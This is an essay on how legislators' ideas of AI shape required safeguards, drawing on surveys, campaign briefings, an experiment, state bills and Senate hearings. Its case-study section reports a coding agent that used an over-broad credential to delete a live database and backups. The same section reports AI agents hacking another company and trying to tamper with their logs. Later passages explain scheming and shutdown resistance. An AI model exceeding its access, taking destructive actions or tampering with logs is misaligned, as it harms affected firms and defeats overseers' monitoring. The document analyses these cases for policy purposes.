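# How Legislators' Ideas of What AI Is Shape the Safeguards They Require

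## How an idea of AI can end up in a law

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that do things people associate with thought, such as writing an essay, recognising a face or ranking job applicants. Legislators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have spent several years drafting AI laws. The drafts require quite different safeguards, such as a label on synthetic video, a bias check on hiring software, or a published safety plan from the developers of the largest models. The safeguards differ partly because the technology varies. In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, Williams and Winters (2025) list companion chatbots, rent-setting algorithms, licence-plate readers and spam filters among the things called AI, and note that no American "AI bill" in that year's session covered them all.

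The idea of AI in a law may come partly from the legislators. A member who pictures AI as a clever appliance and one who pictures it as a digital employee could hear the same testimony and draft different bills. It is hard to establish whether this happens, because lobbying, legal habit and the week's news can also explain a bill's wording.

### Conceptions, frames and safeguards

A legislator's conception of AI, or mental model, is their working idea of what AI is and how it causes harm. Scholars have already looked for such models in the courts. According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Ryan Calo on 'Robots In American Law'*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo found that judges appear to share a mental model of robots as machines that act only as someone directs them, and he considered this model out of date.

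A frame is a way of describing AI in public that stresses some features over others. Entman (1993) writes in *Framing* that a frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy. A senator who calls a chatbot "a defective product" implies that a harmful answer is a defect, that the manufacturer caused it and deserves the blame, and that the remedy is a recall or damages. Entman thinks what a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes. The phrase "defective product", for example, gives a listener no reason to ask what the customer was doing with the chatbot.

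A technical safeguard is a measure built into an AI system or applied to it, such as testing, logging, marking of output, access limits or a way to shut the system down. Much AI law doesn't require any. A right to sue, for example, doesn't itself add a safeguard, though it may lead a company to add one.

Six conceptions of AI come up repeatedly in hearings and bills. In the table, "developer" means whoever builds the system, and "deployer" means whoever puts it to use.

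| AI as | How harm happens | Who must act | Typical safeguard | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A person misuses it or is careless | User or deployer | Rules of use, human review | Written policy, usage records |
| Product | It leaves the developer with a defect | Developer | Testing before sale, warnings, recall | Test reports |
| Decision system | It judges people wrongly or unequally | Deployer, often with the developer | Bias testing, human appeal | Impact assessment |
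| Imitation of a person | Someone takes it, or its output, for the real thing | Developer or operator | Disclosure, watermarks | A label or mark that others can check |
| Hazardous model | Its abilities put mass harm within reach | Developer of the most capable models | Tests for dangerous abilities, security against theft | Safety plan, incident reports |
| Agent | It pursues a goal by steps that nobody ordered | Developer and deployer | Permission limits, monitoring, shutdown | Activity logs, shutdown tests |

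The ideas in these rows overlap, and one legislator can hold several at once. A legislator can also see AI as an agent without seeing it as a person. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) points out that Western law has two main categories, things and persons, and that Idaho and Utah have passed declarations that AI is not a legal person. Legislators in those states can still worry about what AI does unsupervised.

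### Fifty-five analogies

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), the legal researcher Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons and sorted them into five themes: what AI is (a brain, a black box, an alien), how it works (an agent, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a legal entity), what it is for (a companion, a judge, a weapon) and what its side effects are (a pollutant, a source of catastrophic risk). For each comparison, he listed the concerns it emphasizes for policymakers. "Black box" draws attention to opacity and missing accountability, and plays down the human choices behind the system. "Critical strategic asset" highlights races between states, while "pattern-matcher" highlights bias and the limits of what the machine understands.

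These pairings are Maas's reading of the literature. He did not count how often legislators who used an analogy went on to propose the matching rule. He also does not rank the analogies, because he thinks an analogy cannot be wrong, only more or less suited to a purpose. Making Science Public (2025), a researcher's blog, found that the common metaphors had changed noticeably barely a year after its own 2024 catalogue.

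Maas's account of when analogies matter is more useful here than the list. He distinguishes five stages.

1. Innovation. Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison of man and machine in the 1950s, and Soviet researchers drifted towards managing large systems and away from building "thinking machines".
2. The study of impacts. The words for a technology affect which disciplines take it up and which risks they go looking for.
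3. The regulatory agenda. How a government defines "AI" affects which country it thinks is ahead, and so how urgent the matter looks.
4. The policymaking process. Officials who speak of AI as a "product" reach for product-safety law, which does little about risks during development or about harms to rights that do not resemble consumer injuries.
5. Legislation and the courts. US law protects online services from liability for what their users post. A judge who likens a chatbot to a search engine may extend that protection to it; one who likens it to an author may not.

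Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". The virus readers leaned more towards public-health measures, but most of them still wanted law and order, so the metaphor changed opinions only slightly. The effect is harder to judge in historical cases. For over a decade the US military called the internet a "cyberspace", one more domain of conflict beside land, sea, air and space, and then got Cyber Command. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, a summary of Maas's argument, describes the term as strategic rhetoric that helped to justify the expansion. If that is right, the military may have wanted the command before it chose the term.

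### The steps from idea to statute

A conception of AI would have to affect a law in the last two of Maas's stages, which can be divided into smaller steps. The conception suggests a cause of harm. That cause shapes the law's definition of AI and then the legal trigger, which is the condition that brings a particular system under the law. The remaining steps cover the duty-holder, the safeguard and the evidence that will satisfy a regulator.

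A legislator who thinks of AI mainly as an imitator would expect harm to come from deception, as when a viewer mistakes a synthetic video for a recording. The law would then need to define AI as systems that make lifelike material. California's SB 942, for example, covers AI whose synthetic content "emulates the structure and characteristics of the system's training data". The ability to generate such content triggers the law's requirements, which fall on the company that provides the model because it controls the output at its source. The company must put disclosures in the output and offer the public a detection tool, so anyone with a suspicious file can check compliance. *AI Watermarking* (2026), which sorted 43 bills by the content they cover and the measures they mandate, includes SB 942 as an example. These requirements don't address a user who asks the same model for help with malware,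 because the legislator started by thinking of harm as deception.

The first step matters most because it affects who is blamed. The political scientist Deborah Stone sorted the causal stories people tell about public problems into accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent types, as Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories* summarises. A flood is nobody's fault, but a company that knowingly pollutes to save money is to blame. An event involving AI can often fit more than one of these stories, and a legislator's idea of what AI is may decide which one sounds natural.

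The definition also matters because it stays in force. Maas uses the term "governance misspecification" for laws whose key term no longer matches their purpose. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers" using fixed thresholds, which the technology outgrew. A statute can likewise preserve an idea of AI long after its sponsor has changed their mind.

### A coding agent wrecks another firm's systems

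Suppose a software company gives server access to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs with little supervision. When a login fails during a routine job, the agent finds a different credential, which grants more access than it should, and uses it to delete a storage volume holding a second firm's customer records.

Something close to this happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which runs booking software for car-rental businesses. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem in a test environment and deleted the live database and its backups with a single command to the cloud host, Railway. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) relays the account of the founder, Jer Crane, who spent hours helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories and emails. *Brief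 independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a worse case that July, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of another company, Hugging Face, over several days.

A legislator who sees the agent as a tool will say that somebody gave a powerful program access to a live server. The remedy is to require users to keep such programs away from live systems, store backups elsewhere, and have an employee approve every deletion. The deployer carries the duty and uses a written policy and an access log to show compliance. These rules are sensible and would have helped PocketOS. But the agent later wrote that it had broken instructions against guessing and against destructive commands, though that explanation is itself generated text and a poor guide to why the deletion happened. User rules also require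 thousands of customers to guard separately against a flaw that the developer could perhaps fix once, and they do little for a firm harmed by another firm's carelessness if the careless firm has no money.

On the product view, the problem is the flaw itself. The developer should have tested before sale what the agent does when something blocks its path, and should recall or update it when it fails. The evidence is a test report. Testing catches a fault that every copy shares, but it works less well for behaviour that depends on the permissions and servers the agent encounters after sale, which no tester can fully reproduce. The product view also leaves open whose product was defective, because the model, the coding tool and the cloud host's interface came from three companies. Crane put more of the blame on Railway, which accepted a destructive command without confirmation and kept the backups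 on the same volume as the data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that software counts as a product under the EU's revised liability directive, while American law remains unsettled on the question. A duty to test before sale would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a developer's own evaluation.

Someone who thinks of the system as an agent focuses on what it can access and how freely it can act. They would require narrow permissions, human approval before any irreversible action, live monitoring and a working shutdown. The developer and deployer would share the duty, and logs would serve as evidence. Of the three ideas, this one seems to fit the case at hand best, but it has weaknesses too. At PocketOS, nobody could have shut the agent down within nine seconds, so only the permission limits and the approval step would have helped.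 Logs are also good evidence only if the agent doesn't tamper with them. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that METR's president told a Senate hearing that the OpenAI agents had tried to interfere with their logs.

There is also a gap in accident law, which, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), is designed for either a simple tool under someone's control or a person who can answer for their own acts. An AI agent is neither, and the more a legislator stresses that it acted by itself, the more easily a company can claim that the act was not its own. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, answered, "if you break it, you pay for it." That rule settles who pays but leaves open which safeguard the payer should have installed.

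Railway, the host, made the first change after the PocketOS deletion. It recovered the data and broadened its policy of holding deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. None of the three views points to the host, because all three focus on the AI and the people who make or run it.

### Rival explanations

A law that closely matches an idea of AI may still have been shaped by something else. Five other explanations are common enough to need checking in every case.

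Lobbying is the obvious alternative to legislators' beliefs as an explanation for what a law requires. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes regulatory capture, the tendency of rules to shift towards what concentrated industries want, and argues that fast-moving technology makes it worse because companies know much more than regulators. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that industry voices carried disproportionate weight in US state committees on AI. The amendment record is the best way to tell lobbying from belief. If a sponsor describes AI the same way in every draft but a testing duty disappears after companies object, the sponsor's idea of AI does not explain the removal. Lobbying and belief are parts of one explanation when a lobbyist changes the sponsor's idea of AI and the sponsor then changes the bill to match. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for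 this kind of influence in six Senate hearings.

Shared wording is evidence of copying. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) compared states' guidance on AI in schools by counting the exact five-, eight- and ten-word phrases that pairs of documents share, then the sentences that nearly match in meaning. Wording from a template by TeachAI reappears in West Virginia's and Utah's guidance. The counts alone cannot show who copied whom, so a researcher also needs the documents' dates and, ideally, confirmation from the drafters. Legislators may copy a bill because they agree with it, but they are more likely to have copied it without believing in it if its definition of AI does not fit the harm that the sponsor keeps talking about.

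Committee jurisdiction is a less visible influence. Members write bills that their committee has the power to handle. The hearing where Hawley spoke was held by a homeland security subcommittee and titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". A commerce committee might have discussed the same incident as a consumer-safety failure. Researchers could test this influence by comparing bills from different committees about one incident, or by following members who change committees. If members describe AI differently after they move, their committee seat explains the description better than their personal views do.

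Constitutional limits rule out some safeguards regardless of how legislators think of AI. The First Amendment limits American legislators' power to forbid or compel speech, which affects labelling requirements and deepfake bans. The EU may act only under powers its treaties grant, and its power to harmonise the single market suits product rules. Signs that constitutional limits shaped a law include advice from legislative counsel, a redraft soon after a court ruling, and a pair of legislatures that describe AI alike but choose different safeguards under different constitutions.

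The last rival explanation for a bill is a recent incident, and the main way to test it is to compare dates. The Senate hearing came about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, which dominated it. If a sponsor had been calling AI an agent for years before the incident, the incident probably explains why the bill moved, and that idea of AI explains what is in it. If the sponsor first used the word the week after, the incident may explain both.

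There is reason to attribute a provision to a legislator's belief about AI when that belief predicts something that these five explanations do not. The clearest sign would be a sponsor who uses the same idea of AI across several bills and committees, keeps it when it annoys allies, and writes it into details that nobody lobbied over. Such cases are probably uncommon.

### Why public words are weak evidence

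Researchers rarely get to ask legislators privately what they think AI is, so they read documents. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) analysed 40 policy documents because policymakers were harder to reach than AI researchers. They found that 57% of the definitions compared AI to human thought or behaviour, and that 15 of the documents gave recommendations about AI without defining it. Companies and campaign groups had written some of the documents, so although the study is good evidence of the vocabulary around policymakers in 2019, it is much weaker evidence of what any one of them believed.

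Even legislators' own speeches can serve purposes other than stating what they believe. Weaver (2008), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argues that politicians care more about escaping blame than about earning credit, because voters notice losses more than gains. A member who warns of rogue agents may be worried about them, or may want the warning on record in case something goes wrong. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, found that people choose frames partly to get through to other groups and partly to assign responsibility, both of which are part of a legislator's job.

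*Mind The Gap* (2026) observes that policymakers say AI systems "reason" and "decide" because companies use those words in their marketing and because no other everyday vocabulary exists. A senator who says a model "decided" to delete a database may believe that machines have agency, or may just be using the ordinary word.

A legislator's words about AI show which argument the legislator expected to persuade colleagues. Once those words are in a statute, judges in many countries will read them by their ordinary meaning, whatever the sponsor intended. Better evidence of what legislators believe is what they say when they have less to gain, such as in reply to an unscripted follow-up question, in a private briefing or in an anonymous survey.

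## What surveys, briefings and experiments show about legislators' beliefs

Evidence of what legislators privately think about AI is patchy. *Regulating AI*, which relied on state committees' published reports, acknowledges that policymakers' "personal views remain unknown". Political scientists have surveyed a small number of state legislators and a larger number of town and county officials. A campaigner has written up well over a hundred meetings with UK parliamentarians. Researchers have also run two experiments on how the presentation of AI changes people's responses to it, but only one involved legislators.

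### A survey of state legislators

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) invited 7,355 state legislators by email to take a survey in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. In total, 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. Staff could answer on a member's behalf. Nobody from California or Texas took part, and Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

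Before asking for any opinions, the researchers defined AI for respondents as computer systems that "perform tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence" and can do so without explicit instructions. Their examples included spam filters, skin-cancer diagnosis and software that identifies people in photos. They never asked respondents what they thought AI was. The answers therefore reflect attitudes to AI as the researchers had described it, mostly as a decision system, and don't show whether a legislator pictures AI as a tool or an agent.

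Almost all respondents (96%) supported managing AI carefully, but that is hard to oppose, so the forced-choice questions are more informative. In those, 73% said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than not too difficult to address, and 65% wanted to start regulating now rather than wait until people knew more.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
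| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in online recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labour | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The parties were about equally worried about AI but disagreed about what government should do. Most Republicans (53%) preferred that the state monitor AI and offer incentives without formal rules, and another 8% preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Republicans' support for building up government's own AI expertise was about 31 percentage points lower than Democrats'.

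The parties nearly agree about AI in cars and recommendations but split over its use by the police and the military, which they disagreed about long before AI. If legislators' answers came mainly from an idea of what AI is, the parties should differ by roughly the same amount on every use. Respondents therefore seem to have been judging the institution as much as the software. The policing question may have widened the gap, because it included the view of civil rights groups and some researchers that the software simply increased arrests in minority neighbourhoods.

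Jacobson and colleagues also looked for patterns across twelve of the questions, using the 91 respondents who had answered all twelve. The strongest pattern, which accounted for 54% of the variation, contrasted enthusiasm for innovation with concern for ethics and regulation. It was largely unrelated to party, unlike a second pattern, which accounted for 21%.

The sample was small. About a third of the 129 respondents, or roughly 43, were Democrats, so one Democrat changing their mind would move the party's figure by more than two points. The questionnaire also covered little about technical safeguards. Respondents could select the types of legislation they would support, and the option closest to a testing duty, risk assessments for certain AI products, got 45%, second only to privacy legislation at 64%. The list did not include activity logs, limits on what a system can access or a means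 of shutting it down, which few people would have thought to include in 2021.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey of elected county, municipal and township officials, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. These officials don't pass state laws, but their policies sometimes influence them, as Seattle's AI guidelines did in Washington state.

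ChatGPT appeared between the two waves. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect up to 2100. In 2022, 37% expected it to be positive and 35% negative; a year later the figures were 22% and 55%. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, but the shift is good evidence that officials' attitudes to AI can change a lot in a year. It also makes it harder to attribute any law from 2023 or later to a sponsor's long-held views, unless there is an earlier record of those views.

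Large majorities of officials expected more surveillance (83%) and more misinformation (69%). Officials who saw AI as a tool might expect these harms, since both involve people using AI on other people, but those who saw it as an agent or an imitator could expect them too. The policies they favoured were similarly broad. Stricter data privacy rules had 80% support, and 72% wanted regulation to ensure that deployed systems are "safe, robust, and fair", a phrase that could cover nearly any safeguard. A more specific measure, audits for bias in hiring systems, had 52% support. As in the state survey, Democrats and Republicans agreed more about what AI would do than about what government should do about it.

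Only 30% of these officials felt informed enough to make decisions about AI in their jobs, and 52% did not. On several questions, including AI's effect on inequality and on international conflict, between a fifth and a quarter answered "don't know". Since a majority wanted regulation and a majority felt uninformed, some officials must have held both views. That is reasonable, but an official who wants a law without a clear idea of how AI causes harm will probably accept whichever safeguard a trusted colleague or lobbyist proposes, and the law will then reflect its drafter's idea of AI.

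### Comparing AI with people

The state survey defined AI with reference to human intelligence, a practice that Krafft and colleagues had documented in 2019. They reviewed policy documents and surveyed AI researchers, then sorted the definitions from both by whether they compared AI with people or with an ideal standard, such as reasoning correctly or achieving a set goal.

The researchers' definitions of AI were less likely than those in the policy documents to compare it with people. Only 18 of the 98 researchers in the first survey wrote a definition, and 72% of those definitions referred to an ideal standard. In a second survey, 65% of 86 researchers chose a definition of that kind from four ready-made ones. On a cruder measure, the word "human" appeared in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of those the researchers wrote.

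A licence-plate reader does nothing that looks like thinking, but 80% of the researchers agreed at least somewhat that it was AI. In earlier work on city technology policy, some of the same authors had found that government employees did not class plate readers, or software that compares booking photos, as AI or machine learning. An employee with that view could read a new AI law and conclude in good faith that it didn't apply to the plate reader on a patrol car.

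Krafft and colleagues feared that human-like definitions would draw policymakers' attention towards hypothetical machines and away from systems already in use. Of the researchers they surveyed, 83% thought discrimination was relevant to AI, while 42% thought a threat to humanity's existence was. Their concern about hypothetical machines applies less now, because machines that can hold a long conversation or finish a day's programming by themselves were hypothetical in 2019 but are ordinary products in 2026. A definition based on human abilities now covers much of the technology on sale, though it still excludes licence plate readers.

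### Briefing UK parliamentarians

A conversation can reveal a mistake that a fixed-answer questionnaire misses because its designers never thought of it. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings between UK parliamentarians and ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, ControlAI met more than 70 parliamentarians, in roughly equal shares from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. García Martínez's follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, brings the total to 140 introductory briefings by February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of these, and the other 14 were for staff only.

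In the 2025 account, García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. They had mostly used a chatbot occasionally for basic tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" The estimate is a campaigner's impression, and "somewhat familiar" has no fixed meaning, so it is not comparable with the American survey figures, though it agrees with them in substance.

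Lack of time explains much of this. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some peers have none. Hardly anyone in these offices can spend a week reading about AI, so members learn from whoever asks for a meeting. Several told García Martínez that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits. American offices have more staff, but there are gaps in their knowledge too. The follow-up quotes an advocate who writes as Mass_Driver. In February 2025, this advocate met a member of Congress who didn't know that people can't simply read a language model to see how it works.

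The two accounts are most useful for what they show about members' assumptions. One parliamentarian, after hearing about the risks, replied that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, "the board will stop it." Legislators who believe this have little reason to require outside testing, because in their view the company already has a safeguard. García Martínez would respond by asking whether boards always prevent harm, and found that most people quickly conceded that they don't.

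Others wrongly assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme, that is, to pursue an aim covertly while appearing to cooperate. The system only has to work out that some other course serves its goal better than the one its developer intended. A legislator who makes this mistake and also doubts that machines are conscious will tend to dismiss scheming altogether, and may regard a shutdown requirement as science fiction.

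García Martínez writes that members were also very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist shutdown. In conventional software, a fault comes from an instruction that somebody wrote and can be deleted. Developers of a language model instead train a network on huge amounts of data, which then does some things that nobody wrote or asked for. A legislator thinking of conventional software would sensibly order the company to find the fault and fix it. But the developer of a trained model may have no such instruction to delete, and can only train the model further and test whether the behaviour has become rarer.

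These links from assumption to safeguard are plausible inferences. None of the anecdotes comes with an amendment or a vote that would confirm them.

ControlAI's count of supporters is firmer evidence because it records members' public actions. One in three of those briefed by May 2025 backed the group's campaign statement, and by February 2026 the campaign had more than 100 parliamentary supporters. Dividing 100 by 140 would not give a success rate for the briefings, since by then colleagues and constituents were also bringing members to the campaign. Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

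The meaning of the signatures is less clear. The statement opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which is true whatever the signer thinks of the risk. It then says that specialised AI helps growth and public services and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A member might sign mainly because the government had already promised such regulation, or out of respect for the experts. García Martínez advises other campaigners to lead with the famous names because of that respect.

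The meetings also taught members a particular idea of AI. ControlAI routinely says that companies are developing agents as well as tools, and that "AI is grown, not built." A member who later described AI as an agent may have picked up the word from the briefing. The accounts are therefore better evidence of what members believed before the meetings than of what they believed afterwards.

The parliamentarians who agreed to meet ControlAI may not be representative. The group at first sought out those with an interest in AI and later wrote to others cold. People who spend 45 minutes with a group worried about AI are probably more interested in the subject and more sympathetic than their colleagues. If so, Parliament as a whole knew less than the 80–85% figure suggests, and fewer than one in three of its members would have signed. But some may have accepted because they knew little, which would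 make the figure understate Parliament's knowledge. García Martínez distrusts polite feedback and looks for public support or an introduction to a colleague.

Party made little difference to how these meetings went. A background in computing mattered more, as did having a child who worked in technology. This can be reconciled with the American surveys, where the parties diverged on regulation but were close on the risks, because an introductory briefing is mostly about risks.

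### Stories and fact sheets

The state survey followed an experiment that two of its authors, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff, had run on the same legislators in late 2021. Their paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), describes how they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received one of six versions at random. The email contained a story about AI, expert information about AI or, as a control, background on the think tank, and it presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The Schiffs then counted clicks on the links, registrations for a webinar on AI, and attendance at it.

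Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. Both increases are relative. For example, if 3% of the control offices had responded, a 34% increase would bring the figure to about 4%.

One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error, and another was about competition between the United States and China. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that ethical and economic emails did equally well, and that this held for both parties. Schiff and Schiff had expected the economic emails to do better. So at the end of 2021, state legislators as a group don't seem to have settled on one way of thinking about AI.

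Clicks measure only attention, and perhaps only a staffer's. The experiment can't show whether a frame changes which safeguard a legislator prefers, because a member who read about Williams and went on to restrict facial recognition would be counted the same as one who read about China and voted to fund research. Researchers could test this by tracking which bills the same random groups later sponsored, but so few offices clicked that any effect would be hard to detect.

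Offices in well-staffed, professional legislatures engaged considerably more than those in part-time ones, some of which meet for only a month a year. Even with a good fact sheet, then, advocates have the most trouble reaching the legislatures with the least staff support. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were also more responsive than those in states that had.

### The "Dr. AI" experiment

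An experiment on blame comes closer to the reasoning behind a statute, though its subjects were students. For *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) recruited 157 people from psychology and linguistics classes at the University of South Carolina and kept the 122 who finished and could recall the story they were given. In the story, a medical chatbot called Dr. A.I. gives dangerous advice about a common cold, and several people end up in hospital and one dies.

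About half the students read a version that described the chatbot as an agent, which "made an error when it recommended" the cure based on "what it knew" about its users. The rest read a version that described it as an instrument. In that version, the company had created the chatbot and owned the data, and the recommendation "was generated by" the system. All the students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, from 1 to 100.

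The average ratings barely differed between the two versions. The AI averaged 50 in the agent version and 49 in the instrument version. The company averaged 72 and 69, so the agent wording, if anything, went with slightly more blame for the company. Petersen and Almor consider these averages uninformative because many students chose 0, 50 or 100. They relied instead on a regression model that suits ratings clustered at a few values and accounts for how much experience with AI each student reported.

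In that model, students with little experience held the AI more responsible when they read the agent version (p = 0.032, meaning a result this strong would arise about 3% of the time if the wording made no difference). Students who read the agent version also held the company less responsible (p = 0.036), especially if they had more experience. Both p-values are not far below the usual 5% threshold, and the effects depend on the model and don't appear in the plain averages. The results need repeating with more people before anyone bases an argument about legislation on them.

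Experience had a much more visible effect. The quarter of students with the least experience rated the AI's responsibility at 60 on average, and the quarter with the most rated it at 34. If legislators resemble these students, those who know little about AI would be more willing to blame it, whatever words a witness used. But the students were lay readers, mostly in their first two years at university, and each rated one short story alone. Legislators hear from opposing witnesses and have lawyers to draft for them.

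On average, the company got the most blame in both versions, well ahead of the AI. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that talk of AI agents will lead people to excuse companies. People can apparently think that a system acted and still hold its maker responsible, as Senator Hawley proposed doing after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Why Idaho dropped its bias test

Finding out whether legislators' beliefs shape safeguards requires following a bill. Jacobson and colleagues did this for four state laws alongside their survey. The most instructive is Idaho's HB 118 of 2019, which concerned pretrial risk assessment, in which software estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The sponsor, Representative Chaney, a Republican, originally wanted proof that such tools were free of bias.

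That requirement met objections in committee. One member denied that the tools considered race or nationality. A representative of Idaho's criminal defence lawyers argued that the existing bail system was itself unfair and that the bill was a "solution in search of a problem." There were also doubts about how anyone would prove that a tool was unbiased. Chaney turned to a different complaint, that outsiders could not tell how much weight the software gave each factor. An amendment removed the bias requirement. The amended bill, which gave the public access to the documents behind the tools with no exception for trade secrets, passed unanimously.

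Chaney's idea of AI seems to have stayed much the same throughout. He described a decision system whose workings outsiders couldn't see, which is compatible with a bias test, a disclosure rule or both. Opposition in committee explains which of them survived. Lobbying helps explain why there was a bill at all. The head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, was central to drafting and amending the bill. Those companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail.

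Chaney's own beliefs may also have played a part. At the hearing he held up his phone and spoke at length about how people had become desensitised to technology and to the collection of their data, and he seemed to mean it. The argument was also convenient, because it moved the discussion away from criminal justice, where the parties have fixed positions. The record doesn't show whether he made it out of conviction, convenience or both.

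In Illinois, too, legislators' beliefs about AI were only loosely connected to the safeguards they supported. In 2019 the legislature, with support from both parties, required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later an amendment required employers that relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. A Republican supporter described the reporting as "dipping our toe in the water", but some Republicans voted against it. A Democrat, Representative Flowers, had argued that notification alone could give employers cover to keep using biased systems. In both years the legislators were discussing AI that screens job applicants, but they disagreed over how much to require of employers and whether the rules should address race, as the parties also did over a Colorado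 insurance bill.

Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so they may have missed bills that failed because of a strongly held idea of AI. Still, a survey in Idaho or Illinois at the time would probably have found broad agreement that AI needed careful management, and nobody could have used it to predict that one state would drop its bias test while the other added a duty to report on race.

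## How AI was described in congressional hearings, and the licensing and testing plans that followed

The Idaho record covers one bill and a few committee meetings. In Washington, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley questioned witnesses about AI for over a year and then drafted legislation, so it is easier to compare what they heard with what they wrote. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law in 2023 and 2024, and Hawley was its senior Republican. The subcommittee held six hearings called "Oversight of AI". The first three were about rules for AI in general, and the others were about journalism, election deepfakes and the views of people who had worked inside AI companies.

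### "A tool, not a creature"

Blumenthal opened the first hearing, on 16 May 2023, by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software trained on his floor speeches had produced the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. He asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed a Ukrainian surrender. The demonstration presented AI as an impersonator, but senators and witnesses soon turned to other comparisons, as the official transcript shows (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).

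Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the senators to think of GPT-4, then the company's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature". He was answering a question about jobs, and he argued that people control how they use GPT-4 and that it does tasks rather than whole jobs. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), also lists ChatGPT among OpenAI's "AI tools", so "tool" may have been the company's usual term as much as his considered view. Later in the hearing he proposed a test that ordinary tools don't need, which was to check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers.

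Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, called AI "just a tool" and concluded that Congress should regulate risky uses and leave the technology itself alone. She saw no need for a new agency. Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, agreed that AI was a tool but wanted an agency that could license AI developers and take their licences away. He said that a customer can sue the maker of a faulty ladder, and that nobody may build a nuclear power plant without a licence. Altman, who had suggested licences in his opening statement, agreed with Graham.

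A speaker's use of the word "tool" is therefore a poor guide to which safeguard they will support. Their company's commercial position may be a better one. IBM sells AI to other businesses, so rules on uses would fall partly on its customers, whereas OpenAI was already testing its models in ways that a licensing agency might require of everyone.

Other comparisons came with more definite remedies. All of those in the table are from the May hearing except Amodei's, which is from July.

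| Comparison | Speaker | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged food | Blumenthal | Scorecards and "nutrition labels" from independent testers |
| A new drug | Gary Marcus, emeritus professor at New York University | Safety review before wide release, power to recall |
| A nuclear reactor | Graham; Peter Welch, Democrat of Vermont | A licence, with independent testing |
| The car | Cory Booker, Democrat of New Jersey | Specialist agencies and safety rules |
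| The printing press or the atom bomb | Hawley | A right to sue the companies |
| Cars and aeroplanes | Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic | Safety tests that a model must pass before release |

In at least one case, the remedy came before the reactor comparison, which illustrated it well. Welch had introduced a bill to create a digital commission the year before, with social media as well as AI in mind, and he said he had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology.

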